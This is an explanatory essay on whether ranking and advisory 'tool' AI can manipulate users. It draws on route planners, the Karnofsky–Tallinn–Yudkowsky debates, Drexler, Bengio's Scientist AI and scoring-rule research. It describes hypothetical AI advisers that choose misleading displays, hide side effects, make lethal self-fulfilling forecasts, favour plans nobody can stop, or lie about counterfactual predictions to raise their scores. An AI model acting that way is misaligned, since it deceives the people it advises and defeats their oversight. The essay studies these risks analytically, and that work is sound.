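# Can a system that only ranks options and displays results manipulate its users?

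## How a ranking system works and what it shows

A ranker is software that scores a set of options, puts them in order and shows the result to a person, who then decides what to do. Search engines, shopping sites, video recommenders, news feeds and route planners all work this way. A ranker can affect the world only through what people choose to do after seeing its results, such as buying a product or driving a route.

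Rankers became a test case in an argument about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) in 2012. That year Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, which worked on the risks of very capable AI. One of his complaints, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute had neglected a safer design, an AI built like Google Maps, which has no goal to serve and so no reason to trick anyone. Critics replied that choosing what to show can itself steer the user.

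Karnofsky and his critics were arguing about a machine that nobody had built, but everyday software has the two components they disagreed over, a step that scores options and a step that displays the results. The dispute is much easier to follow with an example request.

### One request, from start to finish

When a driver enters a destination, a route planner first needs to find candidate routes. A road network contains far too many to list, and the shortest few are a poor selection because they tend to differ by only a side street or two. *Comparing Alternative Route Planning Techniques* (Li, Cheema and colleagues, 2020) describes several ways to find more varied routes. One method finds the best route, adds a penalty to every road on it and searches again, so that the next search will probably find a different route. Another goes through routes from shortest to longest and keeps a new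 one only if it differs by more than a set threshold from those already kept.

It is hard to say which method is best. Li and colleagues note that the field has no agreed definition of a good set of alternatives. They asked people to rate four methods, including Google Maps, on routes in Melbourne, Dhaka and Copenhagen. The 520 responses gave averages between 3.37 and 3.53 out of 5, with no statistically significant difference. The researchers advise caution, partly because Google's routes came from different road data. The planner therefore makes a debatable selection of routes before it compares them.

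The system then scores each option. In *Google Maps 101*, Google product manager Johann Lau (2020) lists the main factors: predicted traffic, the surface and size of the road, the directness of the route, official data on tolls and closures, and incident reports from drivers. Combining these into one score requires a rule for trading one factor against another, such as how many extra minutes to accept to avoid a gravel road. The quantity by which a system compares its possible outputs is its **objective**. The word also covers the quantity that a training process used to compare versions of the system, which need not be written anywhere in the finished program.

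Here is an invented example, in which the score is predicted minutes plus a penalty for unpleasant roads, and lower is better:

| Route | Predicted minutes | Penalty | Score | Fuel (litres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 30 | 0 | 30 | 2.6 |
| Ring road | 32 | 0 | 32 | 2.0 |
| River road | 31 | 5 (unpaved stretch) | 36 | 2.2 |

Without the penalty, the river road would come second.

A route planner can rank routes by several sensible objectives, and these often put different routes first. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), a paper by Google engineers, compares three: travel time alone, travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, and a score that a model learned from logged trips, with 110 million routes for training. The learning method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the trade-offs that would explain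 people's choices. In the worldwide test on car journeys, the fastest route was exactly the one the driver took on about 39% of trips. The top route matched the driver's on 43% of trips when the penalties were included, and on just under 50% with the learned score.

Recommenders for videos or products follow much the same sequence on a larger scale. Google's teaching material on recommendation systems calls the stages candidate generation, scoring and re-ranking. On YouTube, the first stage cuts billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, and a more precise model then scores these to pick the ten or so that the user will see. Re-ranking makes final adjustments, such as removing items the user has disliked or lifting fresher ones. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on industrial recommenders, lists diversity, fairness and monetization as business objectives that this stage adds. The item at the top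 of the screen may therefore not be the one that scored highest before re-ranking. The **operator**, meaning the company or person that builds or runs the ranker, decides how far the displayed order may depart from the original scores.

When the driver picks a route, the system logs the choice. A ranking model usually learns from such records of what earlier users saw and did, as the survey *All Roads Lead to Rome* (2024) explains. But these logs are imperfect evidence of what people like. The same survey notes that feedback depends heavily on the displayed list, so the same items in another order may draw different responses. Google's 110 million routes came from people who had turn-by-turn navigation switched on, many of whom were presumably following a route that Google Maps had suggested. The engineers concede that their model will learn some rewards that do not reflect what users prefer.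 If an operator retrains a ranker on such logs, the ranker's past results influence its future ones.

### What the scores leave open

The three scores in the example, 30, 32 and 36, determine only the order of the routes. The part of the ranker called the **display step** controls how many routes appear, which one stands out, what words go beside each, and what the screen omits.

Google's *Get alternative routes* describes a mapping service for developers that returns one default route, typically the fastest. Developers have to request alternatives, and they get at most three and sometimes none. The service never returns alternatives for a trip with a stop along the way.

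The sample code on the same page draws the default route last, so that it lies on top of the others, and draws the alternatives as pale blue lines at half opacity. An alternative one minute slower gets the same faint line as one twenty minutes slower. The code also zooms the map to fit the default route, so an alternative that swings wide can run off the edge of the screen. None of this is sinister, and some route has to be on top, but a programmer made each of these choices and the scores did not require them.

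The route that the Google Maps app recommends can also depend on a setting. According to Google's help pages, when the preference for fuel-efficient routes is on, the app recommends the most efficient route if it arrives at roughly the same time as the fastest. When the preference is off, the app recommends the fastest route and marks the most efficient alternative with a green leaf. In the example, if two minutes counts as roughly the same, the app would recommend the ring road to a driver with the setting on. It would recommend the motorway to a driver with it off and mark the ring road with a leaf, although the times, fuel use and roads are the same for both drivers. Engadget's *What the leaf icon on Google Maps really means* adds that the setting is on by default and that the efficient routes can lengthen a journey, so drivers who never open the menu get the operator's preference.

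It is partly fair to say that this setting changes the objective and not the display, because fuel use affects which route is chosen as best when the setting is on. Scoring and display are less clearly separated in real products than in a diagram, which matters because Karnofsky's argument treats them as separable steps.

Even with the same scores, a designer could produce quite different screens for the same trip. The planner might show the motorway alone, marked "30 min". It might show all three routes in equally strong lines, or the motorway in bold with the other two faded. It might drop the river road because few people want gravel, and put a leaf on the ring road. All four screens are accurate, but a driver who would gladly take the river road for the view can find it on only two of them.

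A displayed number can also leave out relevant information. *The potential impact of Google Maps on mode choices* (Peer, Tomori and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that Google Maps' time estimate for a car journey excludes the walk to the car and the search for parking, while its estimate for public transport includes the walk at either end. Comparing the two estimates therefore makes driving look faster than it is.

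Peer and colleagues surveyed 1,321 residents of Vienna in late 2022. On average, the respondents thought that real journeys took 2% to 11% longer than Google Maps predicted. Yet when they chose between means of transport for hypothetical trips, they made only limited allowance for the difference, and mostly when they expected to be faster than the estimate. These were survey answers about imagined trips, and people tend to exaggerate their travel times, so the result is at best weak evidence that people who know about a gap in a display may not allow for it. The gap would have this effect even if nobody at Google had wished to favour cars.

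### Tools, agents and names for the effect

Karnofsky called software like Google Maps a **tool** because it works out the best options and reports them without acting on them. An **agent** chooses actions for their effect on its objective and carries them out. The same route calculation could serve either. A phone displays the route on a map, while a self-driving car drives it. According to the discussion forum LessWrong, the term "tool AI" comes from Karnofsky, and people generally use it for hypothetical systems with general intelligence, not for existing apps.

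An **oracle** is a system that only answers questions. Some writers use "oracle" and "tool" almost interchangeably. Karnofsky distinguished them because his tool has no goal, while discussions of oracles usually imagine a system that has one, either answering well or some other goal that its makers hope to contain.

**Steering** is a neutral term for any change in a person's choice or opinion that a display causes, whether or not anyone intended it. A faint line that leads drivers to overlook the ring road steers them. So does a notice that a bridge is closed, which most drivers would welcome.

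**Manipulation** is objectionable steering, but writers disagree about what makes it objectionable. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) identifies four features that a definition might use: incentive to influence people, intent, covertness and harm. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman note in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) that the most influential view equates manipulation with hidden influence, but they point out that a guilt trip can work even when its target sees what is happening. It is also unclear what it would mean for software to intend anything. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that one might attribute an intention to an AI based on its designers' aims or on effects that somebody could have foreseen. A route planner could count as manipulative under one of these definitions but not another, even if everyone agrees about what it does.

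### Motive, effect and name

Whether a ranker can manipulate its users depends on three questions that need different kinds of evidence. The first is whether anything in the system, or in the process that trained it, favours a display because it misleads the user. The second is whether displays change what people choose or believe, and by how much. The third is whether a given change should be called manipulation.

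Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The missing parking time in a car estimate may shift choices without any motive behind the omission. An operator who takes money to highlight a certain road has a motive, but the highlight has no effect if drivers ignore it. The notice about the closed bridge has a large effect, but hardly anybody would call it manipulation. Much of the argument over tools and agents goes wrong by treating evidence about what a system computes as evidence about what its users do, or the reverse.

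There are three competing answers. Karnofsky argues that a tool has no motive, so it may misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but users should not expect it to display its results in a deliberately misleading way. His critics hold that a system does have a motive if it selects its display by predicting how the person will respond, because a misleading display may then score best. A third view is that motive doesn't matter, because order, emphasis and omission change people's choices whatever happens inside the software, so even a ranker without a goal can steer them.

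Karnofsky's answer is compatible with this last view, since he was talking about reasons to deceive, and a display can shift choices even when there is no such reason. He and his critics do disagree, however, and their disagreement depends on how the display step works. Google's sample code follows a fixed rule that puts the default route on top and makes everything else faint. A system that tried many possible screens and kept the one with the best predicted effect on the driver would be a different kind of program, even if it ended up drawing exactly the same map.

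## The case that a system without goals has no reason to trick anyone

In May and June 2011, Karnofsky debated the Singularity Institute's work with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported it. The record of their phone call and emails, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), contains an early version of Karnofsky's argument. He later presented it to the readers of LessWrong in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). Both versions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can at least match people at any intellectual task.

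### The same calculation with two endings

A driver who dislikes a route from Google Maps can change the settings or close the app, and the program has no score that drops when this happens. This is why Karnofsky says the software has no reason to "trick" him. His point is that no utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is, drives the program. He admits that one could fit such a function to whatever the software does, but one can do that for any behavior, even a stone's fall.

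He generalises by comparing two short sets of instructions, one for an agent and one for a tool. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the best action, the intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and other actions that scored well.

If programmers can separate a program's calculation from what it does with the result, they can make it only report the result. Karnofsky thinks this separation is possible in "most/all modern software". IBM's Watson answered aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have listed its top candidate answers with their scores instead. His claim is about what programmers could do, so software that acts without asking is not a counterexample, though some software, such as a car's stability control,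 would be useless if it only made suggestions.

He is less sure that the separation would hold in an AGI. He finds it intuitive that intelligence involves listing and scoring actions before taking any of them, but says he is not highly confident. He also accepts that some designs, such as an opaque emulation of a human mind, might rule out the separation. Language models also complicate it, because a model that composes its advice word by word need not contain a table of scored actions that a programmer could print.

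The word "maximize" in the tool's instructions refers to finding the largest number in a list. Neither of the tool's two steps is an instruction to make anything in the world larger. Karnofsky calls it a category error to conclude from the word that the tool wants P to be high. On this view, the idea of wanting doesn't apply to the tool, just as it doesn't apply to a calculator.

A tool can still misread a question, as Karnofsky concedes. A route planner might misread a name and send a driver to the wrong Newcastle. The driver may be no better off than if the planner had lied, but the cause is different. The planner would still show the wrong Newcastle if drivers started to ignore the screen. If a system had instead selected a false display for its effect on drivers, that display would lose its advantage once they ignored it.

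### Tallinn's doubts about the prediction step

In an email of 18 May 2011 Karnofsky wrote his machine out as a few lines of pseudocode, an informal sketch of a program. It runs as follows:

1. Work out from the user's request what counts as a good outcome.
2. For each possible action, predict the outcome from the data.
3. Score that outcome, and keep the action if it beats the best so far.
4. Finish with `report($leading_action)`.

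The data and the list of possible actions are fixed. The last line calls up an interface like Google Maps, which breaks the action into parts and displays predictions for different times and conditions. Karnofsky thought only the prediction function needed to do anything that existing people and computers could not, and he asked Tallinn which function worried him.

Tallinn picked the prediction function. He had already warned that a system might have implicit goals, such as an oracle that in effect maximises the probability that its answer is true, and that nearly every AI system has sub-functions that maximise something. He also asked what would prevent harmful side effects when a powerful system worked on a very hard question. By then the two were discussing a machine that could outdo the best human teams at every intellectual task. Tallinn wrote that the prediction function had therefore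 become "a rug" with all the potential problems swept under it.

Karnofsky replied that any system that compares plans must be able to estimate the consequences of an action without performing it, as people do. He saw the function as a formula applied to an action and some data.

That is a reasonable answer to the point about sub-functions, because a program can find the highest score in a list without aiming for any particular reaction from the reader. Tallinn's complaint about the rug is harder to dismiss, because Karnofsky said only that the function would copy the human method of prediction on better hardware. It is difficult to show that a component has no side effects when nobody knows how it would work.

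Tallinn and Karnofsky did not reach agreement. Tallinn summarised Karnofsky's position as three conditions: the first AGI would be of this type, it would have no side effects such as "manipulative answers", and nobody would use it to build a different type. He put the chance of all three holding at less than 10%, and probably less than 1% after weighing other evidence. Karnofsky said this summary wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough. Tallinn's figures are for the three conditions combined, so we can't infer from them how likely he thought it was that a tool would manipulate its user.

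Neither Tallinn nor Karnofsky thought the machine would be safe in everyone's hands. Tallinn imagined a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried it for which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky granted that such a loop would probably be easy to add, but he worried more about a greedy or malicious user, whom the machine would help get whatever they wanted. His claim about trickery therefore covers only what the machine does to the person who reads its report, and doesn't address what that person might do to others.

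### What the argument assumes

Karnofsky does not set his argument out as premises and a conclusion, but it seems to need three assumptions:

- The data stay fixed, and the program does not act on the world to change them.
- The program scores each option by what would follow if somebody carried it out.
- The program does not choose its report for the report's effect on the reader.

Karnofsky allows a tool a few safe, preset ways of fetching more data. If further data would help, the tool can explain why and suggest how to collect them. The assumption matters because a system whose objective covers many answers over time could score better by changing what people ask. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern lists among the problems with oracles that their responses might manipulate users into asking easy and useless questions, or might change the world in ways that make it easier to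 predict.

The rule for scoring options is ambiguous. A commenter under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* asked whether the prediction function considers what happens if humans implement an action or what happens if the program outputs it. Suppose a planner recommends the river road to ten thousand drivers at once. The road takes 31 minutes for one extra car, but the recommendation would fill it with traffic. Predicting its own influence would therefore make the planner more accurate. If it starts to score its outputs by those predictions, the second assumption no longer holds.

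The third assumption rules out a program that compares many screens by their predicted effect on the user. For each screen *r*, such a program could calculate

*V*(*r*) = Σ Pr(user does *a* after seeing *r*) × value of *a*,

where the sum runs over all the actions *a* that the user might take, and then display the screen with the highest total. A misleading screen can win this comparison if it makes a valuable action more likely.

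If all three assumptions hold, Karnofsky's conclusion about motive follows. A display can be selected for being misleading only if some comparison scores it on its effect on people. Under these assumptions, the program compares options, and its scores don't include the probability that the user will accept one. If the system learns, the process that trained it must leave out that probability too, which was less of an issue for the hand-written software Karnofsky had in mind.

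The conclusion does not cover unintended steering, since a fixed rule that always draws the motorway in bold satisfies all three assumptions.

### Whether a route planner models its user

Critics, including Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, replied that a very capable tool would need a model of its user to explain its plans. Some defenders of Karnofsky answered that Google Maps needs no such model, only the two endpoints of a route. They added that Karnofsky had proposed studying a large class of designs, and that danger in some didn't justify ignoring the others.

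This argument mostly holds for route planners. Google's learned score models which roads drivers prefer. But as the engineers describe it, the model does not estimate how a driver will react to seeing one route drawn in a bolder line or an alternative left off the map, and a planner would need such an estimate to select a misleading screen.

The example is weaker as evidence about AGI. A route planner can use nearly the same screen for every trip because routes are easy to show on a map. A plan for developing a new drug might involve thousands of steps, and something would have to select which ones the reader sees.

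### Advice scored on the condition that someone follows it

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) applies similar reasoning to advice. He expects very capable AI to arrive as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task, and sees agents as one kind of product among many. One such service would be an oracle that advises clients how to reach their goals. Developers would optimise it for some measure of performance, and Drexler argues that the choice of measure determines whether manipulation would improve its score.

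Advice produces results only if people follow it, so a system optimised for results can improve its score by distorting the costs and risks it reports. Drexler proposes optimising instead for the results that would occur if the client accepted the advice, so that the chance of acceptance doesn't affect the score.

The earlier route example shows the difference. Suppose the aim is to save fuel, everyone takes either the motorway (2.6 litres) or the ring road (2.0 litres), and the planner can display a false report of an accident on the motorway. The percentages are invented:

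| Screen | Share who take the ring road | Average fuel, all drivers | Fuel if a driver takes the ring road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 40% | 2.36 litres | 2.0 litres |
| False accident report | 90% | 2.06 litres | 2.0 litres |

A planner that scores screens by average fuel use will rank the one with the false report higher. If it instead scores them by fuel use assuming the driver follows the advice, the two screens tie.

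A tie gives the adviser no reason either to lie or to tell the truth, so some other part of the design has to make its report accurate. The method also depends on an action having the same result however the client came to choose it. This is true of fuel but may not be true of an exercise programme, which people might stick to for longer if they overestimate its benefits. An adviser scored only on the results of advice that clients accept could then still gain by overselling the programme.

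Drexler also suggests that an oracle should offer several options with their projected costs, benefits and risks. It could select them by Pareto optimality, which keeps an option unless another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. On time and fuel alone, all three routes in the example pass this test. The motorway is fastest, the ring road uses the least fuel, and the river road falls between them on both. The planner could show all three and let the driver decide how to trade time against fuel.

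Drexler does not expect developers to adopt such designs automatically. He warns that if success depends on demand, the most popular systems may be the most seductive, much as false news stories often attract the most attention. He shows that a system can give useful advice without an incentive to manipulate, but he does not predict that advisers on the market will lack one.

### An AI trained only to predict

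Karnofsky thought that tools should be the default picture of how AGI would work. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues write that the leading AI companies are increasingly focused on agents, and they propose a non-agentic alternative called Scientist AI. It combines a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both track their own uncertainty. One use would be as a guardrail that estimates the harm an agent's proposed action might cause and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

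Training pushes the system towards the probabilities that the evidence supports, which supplies the reason for accuracy missing from Drexler's scoring rule. Bengio and colleagues would also keep the training objective independent of the system's interactions with the world. For predictions that influence events, such as election forecasts, they suggest asking what would happen if the AI did not exist or had no effect.

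Bengio, Richardson and colleagues develop the design further in a July 2026 follow-up paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They call a predictor "disinterested" if it has no stake in the outcomes its predictions bring about. They aim to achieve this through consequence-invariant training, in which developers never reward or select a predictor for what happens after people see its answers. This rule applies to choosing between saved versions of a model as well as to the training score. Developers may add observed consequences to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations for the predictor to explain.

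The design also makes the system treat text as a record of what people said. If a company states that its product is safe, the data record that the company made the statement, and the predictor estimates separately whether the product is safe. This is meant to make the system explain what people say, including their lies and sales talk, without learning to talk the same way.

The 2026 version lets the predictor forecast the effects of its own published answers, which can produce more than one correct forecast. If predicting that a bank will fail would start a run on it, while predicting that it will survive would calm its customers, either prediction could come true once published. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to separate code with explicit criteria. That code takes an output's consequences into account when selecting it, which Karnofsky's tool never does, but people can audit the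 criteria.

The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

Pr(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*.

To define *R*, the researchers group possible predictors by how far their answers fall short of the training target. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor from training would be at most one in ten thousand.

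Those values are invented, and the paper measures neither *R* nor *C*. It argues that *R* should be small because the harms it considers require many coordinated errors, and that *C* should be small because no training signal favours such errors. It also lists requirements for converting ordinary text into labelled statements, but gives no finished algorithm. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that developers build on top of the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026), which presents Scientist AI as one part of a wider safety architecture, says that the design removes incentives to manipulate people or conceal information, but still proposes supplementing the predictor with other, partly independent controls.

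The theorem has little bearing on everyday rankings, because moving a few more drivers onto the ring road does not require a long series of coordinated errors. The training rule is more relevant. An operator would break that rule by testing two versions of a ranker on live users and keeping the one that sells more, even if each version only predicts what people will like.

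## The case that choosing a display brings the motive back

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Karnofsky on LessWrong in 2012. His main technical objection was to the last line of Karnofsky's pseudocode, `report($leading_action)`, which displays the result. Yudkowsky thought this step hid an unsolved problem, because a complex plan can be reported in many ways and the program needs a criterion for choosing one.

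Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, might recommend a pawn move as the only way to avoid losing. If the player asks why, the complete answer is a tree of billions of move sequences, each ending in a position the program rated with a formula. A more capable machine might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, even though no biologist could confirm that the protein would fold as predicted.

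The user also can't easily check such advice against the alternatives. Karnofsky's program loops through every possible action, but Yudkowsky points out that even a route planner takes shortcuts instead. On harder problems, the shortcuts determine which plans the program finds. The user gets one plan, with reasons too long to read, from a search that skipped most of the others.

An obvious fix is to require a report that the user can understand. Yudkowsky objects that this requirement sounds harmless in English but not when written as a procedure. The program would have to do something like model the user and the world, predict how closely the user's beliefs would match the facts after each possible explanation, and choose an explanation on that basis. It would then be comparing its outputs by their effect on a person, which Karnofsky's argument assumed a tool would never do.

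### Four criteria for a good report

Choosing displays by the accuracy of the user's beliefs seems the most innocent criterion, but it can still lead to manipulation, because a report can make a belief accurate by changing the facts. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the commenter Viliam_Bur, whose original version appears in the LessWrong thread *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that the patient will die soon, that nothing can prevent it, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. It has predicted that the patient will respond by suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the forecast of death correct.

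One reader of the thread objected that the answer is wrong by the program's own measure, since the program tells the patient that the disease can't be cured and then counts the death as a cure. Viliam_Bur replied that the builders might have asked only for an answer that was technically correct and cheap. The example works better without the requirement that the answer be cheap. Suppose the patient has a 60% chance of surviving the year. A forecast of death that brings the death about leaves much less uncertainty than an honest forecast. Common measures of accuracy give a higher average score to confident forecasts that come true, so the lethal forecast would score better.

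Measuring accuracy also requires deciding which beliefs to count. A report that improves ten of a patient's beliefs about dosage but leaves the patient wrong about one dangerous interaction might still score high on average accuracy. Yudkowsky's version of the criterion covers only "relevant" consequences, but someone would have to define relevance.

If the program instead scores a report by how good the outcome is, a false statement can get the highest score by leading people to do what the program's objective counts as right. Yudkowsky notes that if it scores a report by how happy the user is, it will favour persuading people to take drugs. In a milder case, a patient gives the adviser five stars without ever hearing about a side effect.

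Requiring the report to be understandable doesn't help much by itself. A short false account is often easier to follow than a long true one, and a program could also meet the requirement by recommending simple plans over good ones.

Yudkowsky offered to find the flaw in any specification that somebody wrote down, but he did not prove that every specification has one or claim that any of these failures was certain. His examples show that each criterion can go wrong when a program optimises it alone. They leave open whether some combination of criteria would be good enough.

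### Two treatments and six ways to score a display

A small invented example makes the differences easier to see. A program compares two treatments and gives A a score of 10 and B a score of 8. It can recommend A with an accurate display, after which 60% of patients choose A and the rest choose B. Or it can use a display that hides a side effect of A, after which 95% choose A. The average results are

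0.60 × 10 + 0.40 × 8 = 9.2 for the accurate display, and

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 8 = 9.9 for the one that hides the side effect.

Suppose also that 20% of patients get the side effect. Readers of the accurate display believe this figure, while readers of the other display guess 5%. In a quiz on what they have just read, 70% of the first group and 90% of the second get everything right, because the second group had less to read.

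| What the program scores | Accurate display | Display hiding the side effect | Which it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treatments only | A 10, B 8 | A 10, B 8 | Neither |
| Average result among all who see the display | 9.2 | 9.9 | Hiding |
| Result for a patient who follows the advice | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| Share who accept the advice | 60% | 95% | Hiding |
| Error in beliefs about the side effect | 0 points | 15 points | Accurate |
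| Share who pass the quiz | 70% | 90% | Hiding |

The neutral rules leave the reader's reaction out of the score. Like Drexler's rule for scoring advice, they also don't favour honesty.

Hiding the side effect improves the average result even if the treatment scores are correct. A's score of 10 may already include a fair deduction for the side effect, in which case A really is better on average and patients are healthier overall when the display misleads them. So the program has an incentive to mislead as soon as it is allowed to improve the result by choosing what patients believe, even if its objective contains no mistake. A patient might still have good reason to object. If the side effect is a hand tremor, a pianist may be much better off with B, and an average score for all patients can't show this.

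A designer might combine two of the rules by taking the average result and subtracting a penalty for each percentage point of error in patients' beliefs. The misleading display gains 0.7 on outcomes but has 15 points of error, so the accurate display scores higher if the penalty is above about 0.047 per point. But if the treatments were worth 100 and 80, the misleading display would gain 7, and the penalty would have to be ten times as large. A penalty that prevents misleading displays about cough medicine could therefore be too small to prevent them about cancer treatment, unless it grows with the stakes.

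### When the summary does the work of the goal

Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, reached a similar conclusion by considering what the user of a superintelligent tool would see. Asked to prevent human suffering, such a tool might list thousands of ways to kill everyone before any cures. That list would be useful, since the developers would notice the mistake and correct the objective. But an efficient plan wouldn't be labeled so clearly. It would be a series of steps, such as funding a certain laboratory or emailing a certain politician, and users would depend on the tool's summary to learn what the steps would lead to.

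For this reason, Armstrong thinks the ability to summarise is nearly the whole problem. The criterion for a good summary plays the role that a goal plays in an agent, and a badly chosen criterion is just as dangerous as a badly chosen goal. If the criterion is that people in the future will agree the summary was good, one high-scoring plan is to rewire their minds until they agree. If the criterion doesn't depend on human reactions, the tool may sacrifice whatever the criterion leaves out, such as people's autonomy.

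If developers train the summariser by asking people which of several summaries is best, people can't answer without already knowing what the plan would do, which is what they need the summary to tell them. They could practise on toy problems or spot-check some results. Armstrong accepts that this is better than nothing, but doesn't think it gives much security for plans that would affect the whole future.

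He also argues that if a plan began with a list of named people to kill, the people carrying it out would give up after the first couple of murders at the latest. A tool that ranks plans by whether they succeed would therefore rank this one low. It would rank a plan higher if nobody could stop it once it had begun, or if nobody would want to stop it until it was too late.

As an invented example, take two ten-step plans that achieve nothing if abandoned. The better plan is worth 10 if completed, but at each step there is only a 90% chance that people will continue. The more attractive plan is worth 8 and has a 99% chance at each step. The chance of finishing is about 35% for the better plan and 90% for the more attractive one, so their expected values are about 3.5 and 7.2.

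A plan can appeal to users without deceiving them. A commenter under the post noted that considering people's reactions could also make the tool's proposals more reasonable, because operators would never accept a plan to kill everybody. This seems partly right, but scoring plans by whether people will carry them out favours both plans that are acceptable and plans that only look acceptable. Predicting which kind a tool would find more easily requires knowing how well its users can distinguish them.

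The tool also tends to rank plans higher if they bring people back for more advice, because almost any difficult plan goes better with a superintelligent adviser on hand. Armstrong concludes that a tool might be safer than an unrestricted agent, but not by much.

### If the user does A, or if the program outputs A

Both arguments depend on the ambiguity in how Karnofsky's tool scores its options. It could calculate either of two quantities for its parameter P:

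*U*(*a*) = expected value of P if the user does *a*

*V*(*r*) = expected value of P if the program displays *r*

This problem came up in the discussion of Armstrong's post, with a bridge as the example. One commenter held that a tool doesn't try to make a quantity P high and only reports which plans would. Another replied that this depends on what P measures. If P is how sturdy the bridge would be once built, the reactions of the people reading the plan don't matter. But if P is the chance that a sturdy bridge exists after the operators have seen the list, the wording of the list is another way to raise P.

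Under *U*, an excellent plan that sounds terrible still comes first, and the user rejects it. Under *V*, it ranks below a worse plan that sounds better, or below the same plan with a better description. Karnofsky's pseudocode fits *U* more naturally, since its prediction function takes an action and a fixed body of data, not the wording of the report. Armstrong's argument about seductive plans requires *V*, or at least a version of *U* in which people begin a plan and may abandon it.

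Choosing *U* does not always make the predictions useful, as the crowded river road example showed. A designer who wants the planner to foresee the traffic it causes has to let it predict the effects of its displays. Only one more change is then needed to let it choose displays based on those predictions.

### Predictions that change what they predict

LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that becomes more likely to come true because somebody makes it, and a self-refuting prophecy as one that becomes less likely to. Abram Demski explored the idea in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a short story about a machine built to make accurate predictions. If the machine predicts that stocks will rise, people buy them, which makes them rise.

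An intern in the story raises the same problem as the bank forecasts, where either prediction could come true once published. A music service would face this problem if a song became a hit when the service predicted a hit and put it at the top of the page, but flopped when the service predicted a flop and left it on page six. An accuracy score can't determine which prediction the service makes, so some other feature of the program will, and that feature may have nothing to do with how good the song is.

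A mathematician in the story is more sceptical, arguing that an ordinary learning algorithm moves its predictions towards past observations and doesn't search for self-fulfilling ones. Its predictions might cycle instead. Demski later wrote that he was very uncertain about this and hadn't meant any of the characters to be right.

A program can drift into self-fulfilling predictions without comparing their effects. In a simple model from the discussion of the story, announcing outcome A makes A happen 99% of the time, while announcing B always makes B happen. The program announces each outcome about as often as it has seen it in the past. Each round produces slightly fewer A's than the program predicted, so it predicts A a little less often, and in the long run it announces almost nothing but B, even though it has no model of its own influence. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always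 About Self-Awareness*, John Maxwell similarly argues that a predictor that knows itself only from the outside could make such prophecies merely because it believes that extremely good predictors exist.

It can be hard to tell in advance which way a prediction will influence people. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) describes a teacher deciding whether to warn students that they may fail. A warning can turn out wrong because it makes them study, but a teacher who gives too many such warnings gets a reputation for false alarms, and may then get students to study more by not warning them at all.

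*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives a medical example in which no prediction comes true. A hospital's intensive care unit gives patients extra care when a program predicts that their risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. If the program predicts 90%, the patients get the care and only 20% die. If it predicts 20%, they don't get it and 90% die. A program that kept adjusting its prediction to the latest results would swing back and forth across the threshold. A program that searched for the most accurate prediction would settle on exactly 70%, the closest it can get to 90% without triggering the extra care, and 90% of the patients would die.

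### Separate predictions for each action

One possible solution is to ask the adviser for a prediction under each possible action. The hospital would then hear that the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it, and could decide for itself. This is close to what Karnofsky had in mind, and it matches the function *U*. But Hudson explains that this gives an adviser rewarded for accuracy a new incentive to lie, because the hospital can check only the prediction for the action it takes.

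Take the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the adviser gave to whatever happened. A higher score is better, and a perfect one is zero. If the adviser is honest, the hospital gives the extra care and the adviser's average score is

0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.8 × ln 0.8 ≈ −0.50.

The adviser could instead report a risk of 90% without extra care and, falsely, a risk above 90% with it. The hospital would then withhold the care, and the average score would be

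0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 ≈ −0.33.

The lie earns a higher expected score because a 90% risk is closer to certainty than a 20% risk, and so easier to predict. Nobody checks the false statement, since no patient of this type gets the extra care. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that the problem is general. If a single adviser makes the predictions and the client always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that the client takes the action they would really prefer.

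Hudson proposes using at least two advisers and scoring each by its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. Pushing the hospital towards a more predictable action would raise every adviser's accuracy equally, so no one's score would improve. With a suitable rule for combining the predictions, the hospital takes its preferred action in every equilibrium (a situation where no adviser could do better by changing only its own report). The main proof assumes that all the advisers know the true probabilities, which real ones would not. In a toy environment, training on this score improved accuracy and removed manipulative behaviour that a model had already learned.

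This result weakens the claim that predicting what follows from each action is automatically safe. But it applies to an adviser that chooses its predictions for the score they will earn. A program that simply reports its best estimate has no incentive to lie, even if someone later scores that estimate.

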